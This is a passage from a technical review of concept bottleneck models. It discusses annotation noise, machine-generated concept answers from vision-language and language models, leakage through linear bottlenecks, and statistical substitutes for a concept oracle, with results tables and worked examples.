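Noise reduced accuracy less with sequential and joint training. At 30% noise, the sequential model reached 47.0%, twice the accuracy of the independent model, which uses the same g. The joint model reached 59.8% at 30% noise and 50.1% at 40%. At 40%, it was only three points below the concept oracle, although its concept accuracy was 57.3%. A small concept-prediction gap can therefore occur because wrong annotations have lowered the oracle's accuracy, even when g predicts the concepts poorly.

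To make training more robust, Park and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where small changes do not increase the loss much. It raised the independent model's label accuracy by 4.7 points with no added noise, 3.9 points at 20% noise and 1.0 point at 40%, so it seems to improve training in general more than it repairs annotation errors. Correcting concepts at test time helped much more. At 20% noise, replacing the ten most uncertain concept values raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 50.3% to 82.0%, but this requires someone who knows the correct values.

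Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* that training can introduce errors even when the original annotations are correct. Developers usually crop training images at random, and a crop may remove the bird's tail while the annotation still gives its colour. Penaloza and colleagues propose a loss that treats each annotation as better than a value sampled from g's current predictions, but not as certainly correct. If the two values agree, the loss does not change g.

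They tested joint models on CUB with more noise where the crowdworkers had been less sure, from 10% of the values marked "definitely" to 40% of those with the lowest rating:

| Joint model on CUB | Label accuracy, no added noise | Label accuracy, added noise | Concept AUC, no added noise | Concept AUC, added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual concept loss | 75.3% | 73.3% | 0.937 | 0.876 |
| Preference loss | 80.0% | 79.3% | 0.952 | 0.913 |

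The preference loss gave better results in every column, but the explanation for its resistance to noise is incomplete. If g assigns probability p to an annotated value, the usual loss changes g's score in proportion to 1 − p, and the preference loss in proportion to (1 − p)². At p = 0.9, the change shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01. At p = 0.1, as might happen when the annotation is wrong, it shrinks only from 0.9 to 0.81. The preference loss therefore reduces the influence of annotations to which g already assigns high probability far more than that of likely mistakes.

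Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong annotations cause smaller changes under their loss, but lowering the weight of the concept loss would also make those changes smaller. In a joint model, a lower weight gives the label loss more influence, and the species labels in these experiments were all correct. That could explain part of the higher label accuracy, though probably not the better concept AUC. Training an independent model with each loss would remove the label's influence on g. The concept oracle would stay the same, because its f would still learn from the same wrong annotations.

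## Can the comparison be made when a language model supplies the answers?

Many recent bottleneck models have no human annotations. Their concepts are questions in ordinary language, such as "Does the review praise the food?", which a language model answers for each text or a vision-language model answers for each image. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) argues for avoiding hand-made concept lists for text because useful concepts depend on the task and context, and so are hard to list in advance.

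Without human answers, nobody can run the concept oracle. A researcher can still measure the difference between the bottleneck model and a black box, but can't split it into a concept-prediction gap and a missing-concept gap.

Some developers use the language model's answers as annotations to train a smaller concept predictor g. Giving f those answers in place of g's predictions shows how much g's errors in copying the language model affect f's performance, but not the effect of the language model's own mistakes. The comparison can also be incomplete, as in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), where the language model annotates only some image-concept pairs. Other developers query the language model about every new input, so the language model is itself g, and they have no other answers to substitute for its own.

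### Machine answers compared with expert annotations

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* tests machine answers on three image datasets that have human annotations. Shapes3D has computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts for colours, sizes and shapes, and the label is whether the scene contains a red pill-shaped object. CelebA has photographs of celebrities, with 39 concepts such as "wearing hat" and gender as the label. CUB has its usual 112 concepts.

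The researchers compared three vision-language models with the annotations. CLIP scores how well a phrase matches an image, Grounding DINO locates things described in words, and LLaVA-Phi3 answers questions about images. Each cell gives precision (the share of reported concepts that are annotated as present) and then recall (the share of annotated concepts that the model reports):

| | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
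|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32%, 30% | 58%, 65% | 53%, 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18%, 64% | 56%, 54% | 97%, 90% |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 13%, 13% | 69%, 67% | 92%, 66% |

All three did worst on plain colours and shapes, perhaps because artificial scenes look unlike the photographs they were trained on. The high figures on CUB should be interpreted cautiously because, as Saralajew and colleagues showed, a model can match class-level annotations just by recognising the species. The prompt for LLaVA also had a slot for the image's class name, which would make matching the annotations easier.

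The researchers then trained bottleneck models on each set of answers. Each cell below gives the F₁ score for the label and then a score for agreement with the human concept annotations:

| Training annotations | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.95, 0.75 | 0.69, 0.91 |
| CLIP (label-free model) | 0.96, 0.31 | 0.99, 0.41 | 0.68, 0.25 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.52, 0.24 | 0.98, 0.32 | 0.60, 0.79 |
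| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.54, 0.17 | 0.95, 0.51 | 0.66, 0.43 |

The researchers call the concept score an AUC, but many of the values are far below the 0.5 that random guessing would give. They may have computed the area under a different curve, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing models on the same dataset.

On CUB, the model trained on CLIP's answers predicted species almost as well as the one trained on human annotations, though its concepts were far less accurate. Training on Grounding DINO's answers instead of CLIP's made the concepts much more accurate but the species predictions worse. High label accuracy therefore doesn't show that the machine's answers were correct.

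The detailed results do not fit the abstract's statement that concept accuracy and concept quality "are not strongly correlated". Across 75 trained models, the concept score had a correlation of 0.86 with disentanglement, which is high when each predicted concept carries information about only one annotated concept. Its correlation with impurity, which measures unwanted relationships between concepts, was −0.76. It was label performance that correlated weakly with concept quality. These correlations pool three very different datasets, so they may partly reflect differences between the datasets.

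CelebA also provides a direct test of whether annotated concepts set an upper bound. When the researchers ran their leakage probe with every concept included, the predicted concepts gave a higher F₁ score than the annotated ones for every bottleneck model, even the one trained on human annotations. The annotated concepts therefore did not set an upper bound here.

### Three sets of answers about restaurant reviews

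CEBaB is a collection of restaurant reviews with human answers for four concepts, each "positive", "negative" or "unknown", and a five-level rating as the label. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, compared these answers with those of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4 and saw three human-annotated examples in each prompt. The middle column shows how often someone would match the human answers by always giving the most common one:

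| Concept | Most common answer | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 40.8% | 77.9% |
| Ambiance | 65.2% | 69.2% |
| Service | 48.2% | 78.7% |
| Noise | 78.7% | 77.7% |

ChatGPT matched the human answers about 76% of the time on average across the four concepts, and for noise it did slightly worse than a program that always answers "unknown". BERT, a much smaller network, matched them 93.7% of the time after training on 1,755 annotated reviews, so its predicted concepts were much closer to the human answers than ChatGPT's annotations were. Some of BERT's advantage may come from learning how these annotators used "unknown".

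With human training annotations, the BERT bottleneck model predicted 67.3% of the ratings correctly, compared with 68.8% for a black box. Tan and colleagues then added 3,000 reviews and six concepts, and used ChatGPT's answers wherever human ones were missing. The bottleneck model's accuracy on ratings rose to 68.2%, but its accuracy on concepts fell to 89.6%. The black box's accuracy rose to 71.8% without using any concepts, so the extra reviews helped on their own. On film reviews from IMDB, where the original training set had only 100 examples, the black box's accuracy rose from 80.5% to 98.9%.

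These experiments cannot isolate the effect of machine answers because the reviews and the concept list changed too. A cleaner test would keep the same reviews and concepts and change only the answers. Tan and colleagues' correction experiment doesn't provide the missing oracle score either, because it used the extended dataset, where ChatGPT supplied many of the "correct" values.

One of their examples shows how a wrong machine answer can go unnoticed. The model missed a complaint about queues in a bakery review and rated the review 5 instead of 4. When ChatGPT's answers replaced the model's, the rating was corrected to 4, although ChatGPT had wrongly marked the waiting area as positive. A person then changed that answer to "unknown", and the rating stayed at 4.

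### Checks on the answers themselves

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early design for text, the Text Bottleneck Models of Ludan and colleagues (2023). In these models, GPT-4 supplies the concept values and a linear f predicts the label. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar design to predict brain activity in people listening to stories. It represents each ten-word stretch of a story by the answers to up to 674 yes-or-no questions.

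To check the answers, they tested the language models on 54 other datasets with known answers. Accuracy was fairly high on average but close to chance on "Is the input about math research?", because the models also answered yes for texts from other quantitative fields. The texts in these datasets were much longer than the ten-word stretches, so the results are weak evidence of accuracy on the stories.

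In another experiment, Benara and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce the answers of one language model, LLaMA-3 8B, and it matched 88.5% of them. Yet the average correlation between predicted and measured brain activity barely changed, from 0.114 with the original answers to 0.113 with the small network's probabilities. Each prediction combines many questions and many stretches of text, so individual differences tend to cancel out. The result shows that f can predict about as well with changed answers, but it doesn't show that the original answers were right.

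Newer models can agree closely with people. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini classified the ideas in 150 research papers, and two of the researchers judged the same papers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A program that always answers "unknown" about restaurant noise has a kappa of 0, even though it agrees with people 78.7% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini's kappas for three kinds of judgement were 0.84, 0.81 and 0.93. These may be somewhat too high, because the researchers had calibrated their categories on the same papers.

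In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), a language model detected ambition in short texts with 98% accuracy and envy with 93%. Four people had annotated 397 examples for ambition and 500 for envy, but the researchers measured accuracy only on examples with confident human answers. This excluded most borderline cases, where a language model is most likely to disagree with people.

### Models that bypass their concepts

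Accurate answers matter little if f can recover the original input features from the concept scores. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that this can happen when a model computes both the concept scores and the label scores by linear formulas. If h(x) is the list of image features, W_c the weights for the concepts and W_f the weights for the labels, then

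label scores = W_f W_c h(x) = W h(x)

The two steps reduce to one linear classifier on the image features. If there are at least as many concepts as features and W_c loses no information, a suitable W_f can reproduce any such classifier, whatever the concepts mean. With fewer concepts than features, W_c discards some of the information in the features, so the choice of concepts can matter.

On ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, linear models of this kind were more than 85% accurate even when the concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. After Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear layer to g, replacing relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 points.

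Their conclusion that the extra layer forces predictions to go through the concepts is too strong. The layer makes accuracy depend more on the concept list, but it does not prevent leakage. The non-linear model reached 85.5% with relevant concepts, so it must still have reached about 60% with random strings, when guessing would give 1%.

They also propose a way to measure a list's relevance before training. For each image, a vision-language model scores how well every concept matches. The researchers take the 100 highest scores, turn them into shares pⱼ that add up to 1, and compute their entropy:

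H = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

Entropy is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.61 when all 100 match equally well. On ImageNet100, it averaged 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for concepts from Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. On CUB, the class-level values of the human-chosen attributes identify every species, yet the attributes scored 4.31, only slightly better than Roman law at 4.49. High entropy can mean that the concepts are irrelevant or that the vision-language model can't recognise them. The measure is therefore useful for rejecting a hopeless list, but not for telling whether the list lacks the right concepts or the model gives wrong answers.

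### What can stand in for the oracle

The closest substitute is to have people answer the questions for a random sample of test examples. Suppose that f gives the right label for 320 of 400 texts with machine answers. Human answers correct 40 wrong labels and spoil 16 right ones, a gain of 24 texts or 6 points. If b labels improve and d get worse among n texts, the standard error of the gain is

√(b + d − (b − d)²/n) / n

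This is 1.8 points here, so the gain is probably between 2 and 10 points. With 100 texts and the same proportions, the range would include zero. The cost can be manageable. *Language in a Bottle* (2022) paid 477 crowdworkers $2,100 in total to judge automatically written concepts, with three judgements per concept. But if f learned from machine answers, the result is the score of a fully intervened model. A true oracle also needs human answers for enough training examples to fit a new f.

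A second substitute is a stronger answering model. If label accuracy rises after refitting f, the weaker model's answers were probably limiting it. But the stronger model might also have inferred answers from a review's overall tone, so the gain could include leakage. If accuracy does not rise, both models may be making the same mistakes, as happened with the question about mathematics research.

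Asking a language model the same question repeatedly reveals only the mistakes that vary. Suppose the model is wrong 20% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, two answers to the same question differ 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time, and a majority vote of five removes most of the mistakes, as it does with independent human annotators. If the model misreads the same 20% of texts every time, its answers always agree and voting changes nothing. Benara and colleagues averaged the answers of two language models to two prompts each, which improved their predictions only slightly. In *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Li and Huai (2026) estimate the uncertainty of machine annotations with statistical guarantees and use it in training. Such guarantees normally require some examples with known answers, so they don't remove the need for human answers.

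Adding questions while keeping the same answering model tests whether the list is too short. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) compared sets of 861, 3,462 and 13,914 questions on measuring text similarity, grouping texts and finding documents. Going from 3,462 to 13,914 questions improved results only slightly. When the number of questions was limited, general ones tended to work better than randomly selected specific ones, so the number of questions is a poor measure of what a list covers.

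Extra questions can improve results without adding a concept. If answers to one question are right 80% of the time, adding two paraphrases with independent mistakes and taking a majority vote raises this to about 90%. Extra questions can also help in Oda and colleagues' method because small models compute every answer from the same black-box representation of the text, so thousands of answers could preserve much of that representation regardless of what the questions mean. Comparing the gain from new questions with the gains from the same number of paraphrases and the same number of meaningless questions would show how much comes from new content.

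### A better answerer or more questions?

Suppose a developer finds that a stronger answering model raises label accuracy by 2 points and a longer list of questions raises it by 10. The four-class example can produce these gains. The short list asks only about the first bit, and the long list asks about both. The weaker model answers correctly 90% of the time for the first bit and 61% for the second. The stronger model answers correctly 94% of the time for the first bit, but the developer hasn't yet tried it on the second.

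| Source of the answers | First bit only | Both bits |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 45% | 55% |
| Stronger model, if 61% right on the second bit | 47% | 57% |
| Stronger model, if 95% right on the second bit | 47% | 89% |
| Correct answers | 50% | 100% |

The developer knows only the 45%, 47% and 55%. If these differences are larger than chance and don't come from leakage, the developer can safely infer that better answers can add at least 2 points to the short list, and that the new question adds 10 points with the weaker model. Adding the question first is also reasonable.

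With both questions on the list, wrong answers lower accuracy with the weaker model by 45 points, so it is not safe to infer that missing questions cause five times as much error as wrong answers. Testing the stronger model on the long list would reveal this effect if the result were 89%, but a result of 57% would look like another small gain from better answers. Correct human answers for even 50 examples would be enough to show the effect, because f would get all 50 right instead of about 27.
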